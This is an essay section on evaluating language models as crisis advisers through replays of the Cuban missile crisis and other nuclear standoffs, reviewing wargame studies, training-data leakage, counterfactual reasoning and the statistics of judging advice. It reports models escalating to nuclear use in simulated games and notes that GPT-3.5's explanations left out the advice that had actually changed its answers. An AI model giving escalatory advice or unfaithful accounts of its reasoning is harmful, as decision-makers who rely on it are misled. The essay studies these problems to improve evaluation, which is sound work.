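Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, describes the two sides as fictional powers with "Cold War-ish capabilities". President Alpha is a young, charismatic, Harvard-educated leader who suffered early setbacks in foreign policy. Premier Beta rose from humble origins, has "pragmatic peasant wisdom" and likes dramatic gestures. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and Beta has 347. Anyone who knows the period will recognise the leaders as Kennedy and Khrushchev, and a language model would probably recognise them too.

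Payne accepts in a note that critics could fairly ask whether the models were copying Cold War behaviour instead of reasoning. He argues that some historical grounding is useful because it lets a model draw on what it knows. He adds that each model played both sides and kept its own style on each. His main argument is that three models with the same briefings behaved very differently, and that they used nuclear weapons, which no Cold War leader did in a crisis.

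This is good evidence that the models were not reciting the end of the missile crisis, but weaker evidence that they were not copying the ideas of Cold War strategists. Those strategists wrote a great deal about how to threaten, when to escalate and how a limited nuclear strike might work, and a model could have followed their books while departing from what governments did. The models' explanations are full of such ideas, including the advantage of seeming unpredictable.

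The game is not a replay of 1962. It has no missiles in Cuba, no photographs, no ExComm and no record of what the relevant side knew on a given day. The results show how three models played this game in early 2026. Newer models have since replaced all three, as he expected.

### Whether the rules cause the escalation

Two explanations for the escalation have appeared in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, mainly blame the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private meetings that the training data doesn't include. Johnson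 made a similar prediction about the influence of writing about escalation.

Panda and Reddie admit that nobody can be certain how a model weighs such material. They also object to treating these games as evidence about people. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement under pressure, so a game between language models provides data on language models. They are right, and this limits what such a game can reveal about Kennedy or Khrushchev. The objection matters less to someone choosing an AI adviser, who wants to know about the model.

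League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the games causes the escalation. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set up a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely. In the first version, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When the analysts then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

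The contrast is striking, but it rests on a few runs of each version, with models that the analysts do not name. A model that used nuclear weapons in half its runs would still have a one in eight chance of not using them in three runs in a row. League and Dawson say that they cannot separate their explanation from the others. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, since his had both a prescribed contest and a menu of moves.

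The rules of his game partly support their suspicion. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory from the other, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough won outright. A threat to destroy cities counted only as an ordinary nuclear threat until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wanted that threat to count in full had a reason to use one first. Even a massive nuclear attack could win the game if the other side did not launch one on the same turn.

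The scenarios also discouraged restraint. The models read in one that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another that backing down would drive allies to the rival. They could see who had gained territory on earlier turns, so they could learn that restraint lost territory even if nobody explained the scoring. A real leader who fired nuclear weapons to win a border dispute would have to worry about more than territory.

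But the rules cannot be the whole explanation. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic threats in a 16-turn game of the same scenario. The models must differ in how readily they respond to the same incentives. This comparison is the best evidence against the critics in Payne's results, though it comes from single games.

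League and Dawson propose an experiment that could settle much of this. It would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario and vary only whether the model chooses from a menu and whether it receives a goal. They think testing the four resulting conditions would take a few hundred runs. If nuclear use rises whenever the model has a goal, with or without a menu, the goal is responsible. If nuclear use stays high in all four conditions, the model or its training is a more likely cause.

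In a replay of 1962, the designer has to tell the adviser what the president wants, and the wording may change the advice. On 16 October Kennedy was certain that the known missiles had to be destroyed. An adviser instructed to get rid of them would be in much the same position as Red in the third version of the game. If the designer asked instead for the course that best served the country, the same model might suggest a blockade because its instructions were different.

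### Six models and groups of students

Unlike these experiments, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people facing the same choices, using four training exercises from American university courses. The exercises covered tensions over Greenland and the Arctic, the US-China dispute over Taiwan, relations between Washington and the Middle East, and a wildfire in the United States. All but the wildfire were set between autumn 2025 and early 2026. They are current problems with invented developments rather than past crises, so there is no historical outcome for a model to recite.

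Each group of students represented one country or organisation. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from three to six options. The researchers gave the same briefings and options to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. They asked each model to act as an experienced analyst, choose actions for every player and explain each decision.

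In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. Gemini and Claude agreed with the students most often and Grok least often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. This is roughly the level expected by chance, since picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choice between 17 and 33 per cent of the time.

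The researchers conclude that models diverge from people as a crisis becomes more complex, but there may be a simpler reason. The students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, while the prompt printed in the paper asks the model for both rounds in one answer. If the models never learned what had happened in the first round, they were solving a different problem in the second. It would also help to know how often two groups of students agree with each other, since another group might do no better than 54 per cent.

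The models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the students' choices also became somewhat harsher. Yet the models justified their decisions mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk. About a third of the explanations fell into the most common category, "strategic stability and de-escalation". Its definition also includes deterrence and the balance of power, so it could cover arguments for threatening an opponent. The explanations therefore don't clearly contradict the idea that training has made the models reason mainly in terms of nuclear threats. GPT-4o sorted the explanations, and people checked only some of them.

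Even so, responses from three companies' models mostly emphasized restraint in these exercises, while models from the same companies readily chose nuclear options in Payne's game. Some of the model versions differed, but the setting probably explains more of the contrast. The students' exercises offered diplomatic summits, sanctions and surveillance, and nobody won by seizing territory. A model's record in one kind of exercise is therefore a poor predictor of its advice in the other.

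### Two recent cases involving Iran

Testers can replay a recent event by asking a model directly for advice, as Alex de Waal did in a test for the World Peace Foundation. Claude's memo on attacking Iran gave odds for a quick collapse and for a long regional war. It also put the chance of a stalemate that left hardliners in control at 35 to 45 per cent, and described a deal with factions of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as too speculative for a number.

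The memo's most useful passage is about the alliance between Israel and the United States. It argued that the two countries would have different target lists and had to agree before the operation on whose list to follow. It added that Israel would tolerate a long war of attrition, while the United States could not sustain one with the Strait of Hormuz closed. It also recommended weighing the attack against alternatives such as sabotage and sanctions. A president could have used this advice whether or not the memo's odds were right.

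De Waal wrote the prompt after the attack, so its wording may also have shaped the answer. He specified that the operation would start with the killing of Iran's supreme leader, which is fair because a real national security adviser would have known the plan. But he also asked for the risks of retaliation, which steered the model toward them. Someone who had asked in February for the benefits of an attack might have received a more encouraging memo. De Waal also reports only one memo, so we can't tell how much the odds would change if Claude wrote it again.

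Iran's 2025 missile strike on an American base in Qatar, which James Johnson has discussed as an example of restraint, would be a harder case to replay. An adviser in Washington would have had to judge whether the strike was a limited response or the start of something larger, before anyone knew that it would stop there. A fair prompt would describe the missiles, the target and any messages from Tehran in the order Washington learned of them, without calling the strike "restrained", which would give away the conclusion.

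### How knowledge of the ending gets in

A language model learns by predicting text, so training-data leakage includes both its memory of what Kennedy did and its skill at continuing a passage the way similar passages continued. A prompt that mentions 16 October, U-2 photographs and missile sites in Cuba resembles the opening of many histories, and in nearly all of them the next important event is a blockade. The model might recommend a blockade because the arguments favour it or because the word usually comes next, and its answer would look the same either way.

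Later knowledge can also affect advice that never mentions it. A model that has learned that Khrushchev withdrew the missiles may be too confident that he will give way. One that has learned about the tactical warheads may rate an invasion as riskier than the evidence at the time justified. Most historians praise Kennedy's patience and criticise the Joint Chiefs, so a model may favour the patient option because of its good reputation. People who know the outcome have a similar problem, but designers cannot choose a model that has never heard of the crisis.

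Asking a model to explain its advice doesn't reliably show whether it relied on knowing how the crisis ended. In the student's experiment with a misleading AI, GPT-3.5's explanations often left out the advice that had changed its answer, and a model could just as easily leave out the influence of a crisis's ending.

There is some direct evidence that models recite history. League and Dawson also ran games set in the Napoleonic Wars, and France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They link this to research from MIT and Boston University, which found that language models do worse on familiar tasks under unfamiliar conditions. They do not report how many Napoleonic games they ran, so the example shows that models can recite history but not how often they do.

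### Ways to keep the ending out

The easiest remedy is to disguise the crisis, as the Hermanns did for human players in their simulation of 1914. The designer changes the names, places and dates but keeps the facts that matter to the decision. The model can still recognise the crisis if too many details remain, as with the Harvard-educated president and the peasant premier. Removing too many deprives the adviser of facts it needs. In 1962 those included the Bay of Pigs, the missiles in Turkey and the fear of a Soviet move against Berlin, each of which is distinctive enough to identify the crisis.

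The designer should ask the model afterwards what it recognised, as with human players. If it names the missile crisis, the disguise has failed. Not naming it is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model may follow a familiar pattern that it cannot name.

Another remedy is to alter a fact so that the sensible advice changes, and see whether the model's advice changes too. The two methods work best together. In an invented example, a researcher runs four versions of the crisis 100 times each.

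| What the model reads | Runs that recommend a blockade |
|---|---|
| Real names and facts | 95 |
| Invented names, same facts | 70 |
| Invented names, plus a report that a strike is certain to destroy every missile | 30 |
| Real names, plus the same report | 90 |

The new report removes one of the strongest arguments against a strike. When it is added, the model supports the blockade in 40 fewer runs if the names are invented, but in only 5 fewer if they are real. The model mostly ignores the new evidence when it recognises the crisis. A single run with the real names would not have revealed this, because the advice would have looked wise.

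The drop from 95 to 70 is harder to interpret. It might measure how much the model had relied on its memory of 1962, or the disguise might have removed background that supported a blockade. The researcher could check by restoring that background in disguised form, for example by mentioning an earlier failed landing on the renamed island.

League and Dawson want to do something similar on a larger scale. They would start with a scenario that matches history exactly, then move it further and further from the record until the model stops giving the historical answer. They also expect a model to recite less when it has detailed information about the situation, which they could test by varying the amount of detail. This would take a lot of work, because somebody has to build several believable versions of each crisis and run each one many times.

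Changing the facts of a crisis also makes the advice harder to judge. Researchers can no longer compare it with what actually happened, so experts have to agree on what good advice would be. They would easily agree that an attack is more attractive if the strike is guaranteed to succeed, but they might not agree on how a friendlier letter from Khrushchev should change the answer.

The run with a hardline Kennedy in the simulation by Guo and colleagues is a partial test of this kind. It ended in fighting, so the models did not simply reproduce the real ending. But the researchers had changed the president's character and kept it fixed, so the run did not test whether a model would revise its own judgment after receiving new evidence, as an adviser must.

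The most thorough remedy would be to train a model only on text written before the crisis. A model whose training text stopped on 15 October 1962 could not recite how the missile crisis ended. The designers could also use it to test O'Hanlon's prediction that a machine trained on the thinking of 1962 would favour an attack. They could train one version on military manuals and another on diplomatic history, then compare the advice the two versions give.

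The experiments with named models all used general-purpose commercial systems, so there is no evidence yet of how a period model would perform as an adviser in a crisis. Training one from scratch would cost far more than disguising the crisis. It would also have much less text to learn from than a current model, and might give bad advice because it was less capable. The designers would need to keep misdated documents and modern introductions to old books out of the training text. They would then have to teach the model to answer questions without using modern examples, which might bring later knowledge back in.

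The designer would still have to carefully assemble the documents given to such a model, because the photographs, the intelligence reports and Khrushchev's letters were secret and would not be in its training text. A designer who knew how the crisis ended could still choose the documents that point to a blockade.

For recent crises, an easier method is to use a model whose training finished before the crisis began and give it no internet access. De Waal's test came close to this, but he identified the model only as Claude, so readers cannot tell when its training ended. Researchers would have to keep old models available and record exactly what they gave each model. They would also have few crises to work with, and none so far has brought two leaders as close to nuclear war as Kennedy and Khrushchev were.

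## How much a replay can prove

Suppose a language model reads the papers that ExComm had on 20 October 1962 and recommends an air strike. Kennedy chose a blockade, so nobody can observe what the strike would have done. If the model recommends a blockade instead, the record shows what followed, but only for one run of events. The same blockade might have ended in war if Savitsky had stayed angry a little longer aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. Judging either recommendation as good or bad therefore relies on a counterfactual.

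In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000), Richard Ned Lebow, a political scientist who has written a good deal about the missile crisis, argues that ordinary history depends on counterfactuals. Many historians and political scientists dismiss them as speculation, but anyone who says that the blockade made Khrushchev withdraw his missiles is also saying that he would have kept them without it. Lebow thinks counterfactual and ordinary historical claims are both only as strong as their evidence and reasoning.

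### Testing one claim about an air strike

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for telling a sound counterfactual from a poor one.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow |
| Logical consistency | The change must not undermine the assumptions that link it to the result |
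| Historical consistency | Change as few known facts as possible |
| Theoretical consistency | The links should agree with well-established theory |
| Statistical consistency | The links should agree with well-established regularities |
| Projectability | The claim should imply something else that researchers can check |

A judge who marks down a recommendation to bomb Cuba probably believes that an air strike would have led to nuclear war. That claim is too vague to test. An "air strike" could mean an attack on the missile sites alone or a wide campaign followed by an invasion. Firing a single Luna rocket at a beach would have been nuclear use, but not yet a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. "Would have led to" could mean certainty or only a higher risk.

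The claim must also be internally consistent. A war that starts with the Soviet tactical warheads requires an invasion as well as an air strike, but a war could also start with missiles that the bombers missed. According to *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), a study of pre-emptive attacks on weapons programmes, the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the missiles but could not guarantee destroying them all. If each of the eight missiles thought ready on 20 October had an independent 90 per cent chance of being hit, the chance of destroying all eight was 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

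The air strike also needs a cause. It is safer to suppose that Kennedy, who on 16 October wanted to destroy the missiles, never changed his mind than to suppose that Richard Nixon won the 1960 election and ordered the strike. Lebow considers the Nixon scenario, which sounds plausible because Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy. But for the same reason, Nixon might have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

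That version does well on historical consistency. ExComm discussed an air strike at length and on tape, so it meets even the strict rule of the historian Niall Ferguson, who allows only alternatives that people at the time considered and recorded. In Elman, Ferguson and Mueller (2017), *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"*, he defends the rule by arguing that historians have no other way to learn what people had contemplated. Jack Levy, a political scientist, would also admit options that the leaders never considered. This matters for replays because an AI adviser would be most useful if it found an option that nobody in the room had thought of. Ferguson's rule would exclude that option, and judges who drop the rule have very little evidence for assessing it.

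Theory gives no clear answer about the strike. Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* puts the American force at about 177 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet one at probably 20 to 44. An American first strike could have destroyed most of the Soviet missiles, so a believer in deterrence might conclude that Khrushchev would not have dared retaliate, but someone who studies accidents would worry about officers firing without orders. Ferguson would drop the theoretical criterion, because he thinks history has no well-established generalisations. Statistics help even less, because in 1962 no country had bombed another's nuclear missiles and there was therefore no base rate.

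Researchers can check some of what follows from the claim that an air strike followed by an invasion of Cuba would have led to nuclear war. If the claim is right, Soviet records should show that nuclear weapons were on the island and that somebody was prepared to fire them. The warheads were there, and the Soviets had plans to use them against a landing. But Moscow also sent cables forbidding their use without an order, which is evidence against the claim. It is reasonable to conclude that such an attack would have been much more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers knew, but not that it would have led to nuclear war.

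Such claims are weaker than they sound when they depend on a long chain of events. Lebow points out that if each of five steps has a 50 per cent chance, the whole chain has only a 3 per cent chance. For Cuba, using invented numbers, suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that an invasion follows the strike, an 80 per cent chance that Soviet troops then have tactical warheads within reach, a 40 per cent chance that somebody fires one, and an 80 per cent chance that the Americans reply with nuclear weapons. The chance that the strike leads to an American nuclear reply through these steps is then about 18 per cent.

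0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.18, or 18 per cent

But nuclear war could have begun in other ways, such as a Soviet move against Berlin. If the first route had an 18 per cent chance and the others together had an independent 15 per cent chance, the total risk was 1 − (0.82 × 0.85), or about 30 per cent. So a judge should not dismiss the danger of a strike merely because one detailed story about it is improbable.

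On the same numbers, there is a 70 per cent chance that the strike does not lead to nuclear war. Frank Harvey, another political scientist whose views Elman and colleagues discuss, thinks scholars neglect this kind of case, in which the decision is different but the outcome is the same. In his view, they focus instead on comparing what happened, here a blockade followed by peace, with a world in which both the decision and the outcome are different, here a strike followed by war.

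### What the Soviet evidence settled

In their chapter on Cuba in Tetlock and Belkin's book, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein studied counterfactuals, including some that the leaders themselves had acted on. Kennedy believed that Khrushchev had sent the missiles because he doubted the president's resolve. On this view, Khrushchev would not have sent them if Kennedy had been firmer over the Bay of Pigs or Berlin, so Kennedy had to be firm this time. Former officials and scholars repeated the argument for years, and Lebow thinks it helped shape later decisions, including the intervention in Vietnam.

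Evidence that emerged from the Soviet Union under Gorbachev suggests that Khrushchev overestimated rather than underestimated Kennedy's resolve. He thought Kennedy was preparing to invade Cuba, and sent the missiles in secret because he feared that the US Navy would stop them if it knew.

How judges score a replay depends partly on what they believe about the crisis. Judges in 1970 might have praised an adviser's memo for blaming the crisis on earlier American weakness, while judges who know the Soviet evidence would mark it down. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the public still largely pictures a heroic president and his brother forcing the Soviets to back down. A judge who grew up with that story may give too much credit to firmness.

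The evidence has not settled how much each of Khrushchev's goals mattered to him. Lebow and Stein spent several years on a book about Cold War crises, working in the archives of four countries and interviewing former officials. They still found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's key decisions. Khrushchev had told various officials what they wanted to hear, and Lebow and Stein suspect that he was never clear himself about which goal came first.

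More documents might narrow that uncertainty, but they could not show how Khrushchev would have responded to an air strike, because he never had to decide. Even a written plan for retaliation would show only what Soviet officers had prepared to do.

### Judges who know the ending

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement. He gave readers a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and listed several possible endings. Readers who learned that a particular ending had occurred rated it more likely than readers who had not been told did. The effect persisted even when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending. Telling a judge to ignore what happened in 1962 is therefore unlikely to work.

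In experiments published in 2001 as *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when some form of peaceful ending to the missile crisis had become inevitable, and when all the more violent endings had become impossible. These are logically the same question, since the crisis had to end one way or the other. But Lebow reports that the experts saw substantially more room for a different outcome when asked about violent endings, even though they answered the two questions close together.

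The experiments also tested the effect of breaking a broad possibility into detailed ones, which psychologists call unpacking. Some of the experts first divided the violent endings into narrower kinds, according to whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean, whether it caused more than 100 casualties and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. They then rated violence as more likely. When Tetlock and Lebow added up the estimates for the separate kinds, the total for peace and violence together came to well over 100 per cent.

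In an invented example, an expert puts the chance of a peaceful ending at 80 per cent and of a violent one at 20 per cent. When asked about each kind of violence separately, the expert gives 12 per cent to a clash at sea, 10 to a limited air strike, 8 to fighting in Berlin and 6 to nuclear war. Those add up to 36 per cent, which with the 80 per cent for a peaceful ending makes a total of 116.

The expert has made a mistake, but the arithmetic does not settle whether 20 or 36 is closer to the truth. People may overlook dangers when they think about violence in general, or give each danger too much weight once somebody describes it. Lebow prefers the more favourable explanation, that detailed alternatives remind people how uncertain they once were, but he acknowledges that the method uses one bias to reduce another. He cites an experiment in which people read imagined life histories of patients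 who had finished therapy. They rated those futures as more likely than people who had not read them did, even after the experimenters told them the stories were hypothetical.

*Facing Nuclear War* (Lebow, 2023) argues that rigorous counterfactual analysis shows the risk of runaway escalation was higher than people generally assume. What historians have learned about the submarines and the tactical warheads supports this view. But when a scholar lists many ways the crisis could have gone wrong, readers may raise their estimates of the risk partly because the danger has been split into separate scenarios.

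Language models can write plausible scenarios quickly, which is a practical problem for anyone scoring their advice. If one memo warns that an air strike could escalate and another describes five ways it might, a judge may find the second more persuasive even if it contains no better evidence. Designers can reduce this effect by limiting every memo to the same length and number of scenarios. They can also ask judges for the probabilities of both peaceful and violent endings, and return any that do not add up to 100 per cent.

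The choice of judges can also affect the verdict. Lebow reports that the scholars who trusted general theories most were also the most dismissive of plausible counterfactuals. If a counterfactual sent history in a new direction, they were the most likely to suggest later events that would return it to its original course. A panel of such scholars might decide that almost any reasonable advice would have led to the same peaceful ending, while other historians might think the same advice had risked a war. The designer of a replay should therefore recruit both kinds of judge and publish their scores separately.

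### Crises that all ended without nuclear war

None of the crises in these replays ended in nuclear war. If one had, there might be no archive to build a replay from and no researchers to run it. Having only crises that avoided nuclear war to study makes caution look safer than it may be.

Two advisers could each follow a fixed rule and ignore the evidence, one always advising restraint and the other always treating the threat as real and urging action.

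| Replay | Always restraint | Always action |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, October 1962 | Looks right | Looks reckless |
| Petrov's alarm, September 1983 | Looks right | Looks wrong |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | Looks right | Looks wrong |
| Israel, 5 October 1973 | Advises against mobilising and looks wrong | Looks right |

An adviser that always counsels restraint has a perfect record until the missed attack of 1973 is included, which lowers it to three right out of four and adds a serious failure. But a replay of 1973 has to specify what restraint means. Advising Israel not to mobilise on 5 October would have been a mistake, though an adviser could still sensibly have supported Meir's decision the next day not to strike first.

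Adding one case leaves the set unbalanced, so an adviser that never reads the evidence and always gives the same answer can still get a respectable three in four right. A designer could add other attacks that governments failed to expect, such as Pearl Harbor, until real threats and false alarms were equally common. The same adviser would then be right only half the time, and one that used the evidence well should do better. But the designer would have chosen the even split, so it would not show how common real attacks are.

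The crisis over Kissinger's alert later that October also ended without nuclear war, so an official could cite it to support alerts as easily as another could cite 1962 to support patience. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes a long dispute of this kind. Advocates of a larger American arsenal say four cases prove that a nuclear advantage gives a country leverage: Cuba, the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union, the 1973 war and the Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan. The paper reviews the same cases and argues that advocates have neglected the documents or read them selectively.

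### How little ten good replays prove

Suppose an adviser goes through ten replays without giving disastrous advice, and suppose that they are independent, so that the result of one does not help to predict the result of another. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of ten replays with no failure is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the results, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

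(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

An adviser that gave disastrous advice in 26 per cent of crises would still pass all ten replays one time in twenty. Ten successes therefore cannot rule out a failure rate that high, which few presidents would accept in a nuclear crisis. The actual rate may be lower.

| Independent replays with no failure | Highest failure rate compatible with them, at 95% confidence |
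|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One failure in ten replays would raise the upper limit on the adviser's failure rate to about 39 per cent, from 26 per cent with no failures. To show that an adviser fails in no more than 1 per cent of crises, a researcher would need about 300 successes in a row, and there have been far fewer than 300 nuclear crises.

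Running the Cuban replay 300 times would show only how reliably the model gives acceptable advice about Cuba. A model could handle Cuba well every time and still miss the signs of an attack in 1973. The crises also aren't independent. The two in 1983 came about six weeks apart and involved the same Soviet leaders, who feared a surprise attack. All the crises in these replays took place during the Cold War, and any model will have learned about them from overlapping books. If ten replays are worth only about three independent ones, the limit rises to 63 per cent.

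The calculation also assumes that judges always recognise disastrous advice. They can't observe its consequences, so they will miss some. If they catch only half of it, an observed failure rate of up to 26 per cent means a true rate of up to 52 per cent.

### Judging the advice instead of the outcome

Knowing that a crisis ended peacefully tells a judge surprisingly little about the advice. Suppose a judge cannot tell whether a recommended course carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war or a 30 per cent risk, and thinks the two equally likely. The leader follows the advice and there is no war. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it was the safer course is now

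0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.56, or 56 per cent.

The peaceful ending raised the judge's estimate of the chance that the adviser had recommended the safer course only from 50 to 56 per cent. War would have been stronger evidence against the advice, but would still have left a one in four chance that the adviser had recommended the safer course (0.1 / 0.4).

Some of the danger in October 1962 had little to do with what ExComm decided. On 27 October, American fighters took off in Alaska to defend a U-2 that had strayed over Siberia. According to the Cold War International History Project (2024), each fighter carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles. If a pilot had fired one and started a war, an adviser's recommendation of a blockade a week earlier would have been no less well reasoned.

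Judges should score what the adviser did with the information it had, which they can do without knowing what an air strike would have caused. They can check whether it noticed that two estimates conflicted, counted one report twice or treated a guess about Khrushchev as a fact. They can also check whether it said what evidence would change its recommendation.

This standard would sometimes favour an adviser whose recommendation now looks wrong. On 20 October one adviser might have recommended a blockade on the grounds that Khrushchev always backed down, ignoring the enormous risk he had just taken. Another might have leaned towards a strike but asked who controlled the warheads and how many missiles the pilots would miss. The second adviser would have been more useful to Kennedy, because the answers to its questions could have changed both its recommendation and Kennedy's mind.

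However, judges need to assess the recommendation as well as the reasoning, because a fluent memo can look careful and still contain a bad recommendation. They should use the information set and their own estimates of the risks. They will disagree about some of those estimates, and that disagreement is worth recording because averaging the scores would hide how uncertain they are.

### What replays can do well

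A replay can show how an AI adviser reasons about a hard case, but not how the crisis would have gone with AI. A country able to build such an adviser in 1962 would also have had much better satellites and weapons, and the Soviet Union might have had an AI of its own. Lebow calls changes on this scale "miracle" counterfactuals. He thinks they are still worth using because they can make people consider problems they would otherwise have missed.

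Lebow describes a counterfactual exercise with this sort of practical aim. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, the agency asked a team of counterintelligence experts how it could have caught him earlier. They imagined procedures that might have been in place and asked which would have exposed him. They knew a lot about Ames's personality and how his Soviet handlers worked, so they could do this with some precision. The exercise could identify weaknesses in the agency's security without proving that a particular procedure would have caught Ames.

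Replays are also better at finding faults than at proving that an adviser is safe. An adviser that writes ten good memos could still fail in many other cases, but one memo that treats two copies of the same report as independent evidence proves that the adviser can make that mistake. Training-data leakage makes good advice about Cuba weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the model may have read how the crisis ended. If it gives terrible advice despite having read that, there is a strong reason not to trust it with a new crisis.

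To find such faults, a designer should change one fact at a time, such as General Sweeney's report that an air strike would probably miss some of the missiles, and keep the rest of the file the same. The designer should also make changes that ought not to matter, such as reordering the documents. If those changes alter the recommendation over many runs, the adviser is responding to something other than the evidence.

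Lebow objects to "surgical" counterfactuals that change one thing and hold the rest constant. He compares history to a spring mattress, in which pressure on one spring shifts the others. If Sweeney had been able to guarantee a perfect strike, the Joint Chiefs would have argued differently and some of the papers in the file would not exist. This is a serious objection to using the altered replay to predict what would have happened in 1962, but it matters less in a test of an adviser, as long as the designer removes any document that plainly contradicts the new report.

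According to Elman and colleagues, the historian Francis Gavin warns that scholars who use counterfactuals may concentrate on accidents and details, which are easy to change, and neglect deeper causes. A designer can rewrite Sweeney's report in a minute, but rewriting seventeen years of hostility between Washington and Moscow would take a new set of documents. Replays that change one fact at a time will therefore show more about how an AI adviser handles a report than about its general beliefs about the Soviet Union. Those beliefs need separate tests, such as asking the adviser to explain the same Soviet action in several different ways.

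The designer should also fix the scoring before anyone sees the advice. Otherwise the judges can adjust their standard until a favoured model does well, much as the builders of early models could adjust their rankings until the result was a blockade. For the meeting on 16 October, judges might give credit for asking who could fire the missiles and for noticing that nobody knew when they would be ready, but they should give none merely for recommending a blockade. The designer should also define disastrous advice beforehand, set the number of runs and decide how to treat a memo that mentions a fact nobody in Washington knew. The researchers should then publish every run, because a few selected memos could make almost any model look wise.

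As a further check, the designer could rewrite Taylor's case for a strike and Thompson's case for a blockade in the style of the machine's memos, remove the names and mix the two cases in with those memos. They could also write a careless argument for a blockade and a careful one for a strike. If the judges still prefer whichever memo recommends a blockade, they are probably rewarding it for matching what Kennedy did, and the machine's score is very weak evidence that its advice was good.
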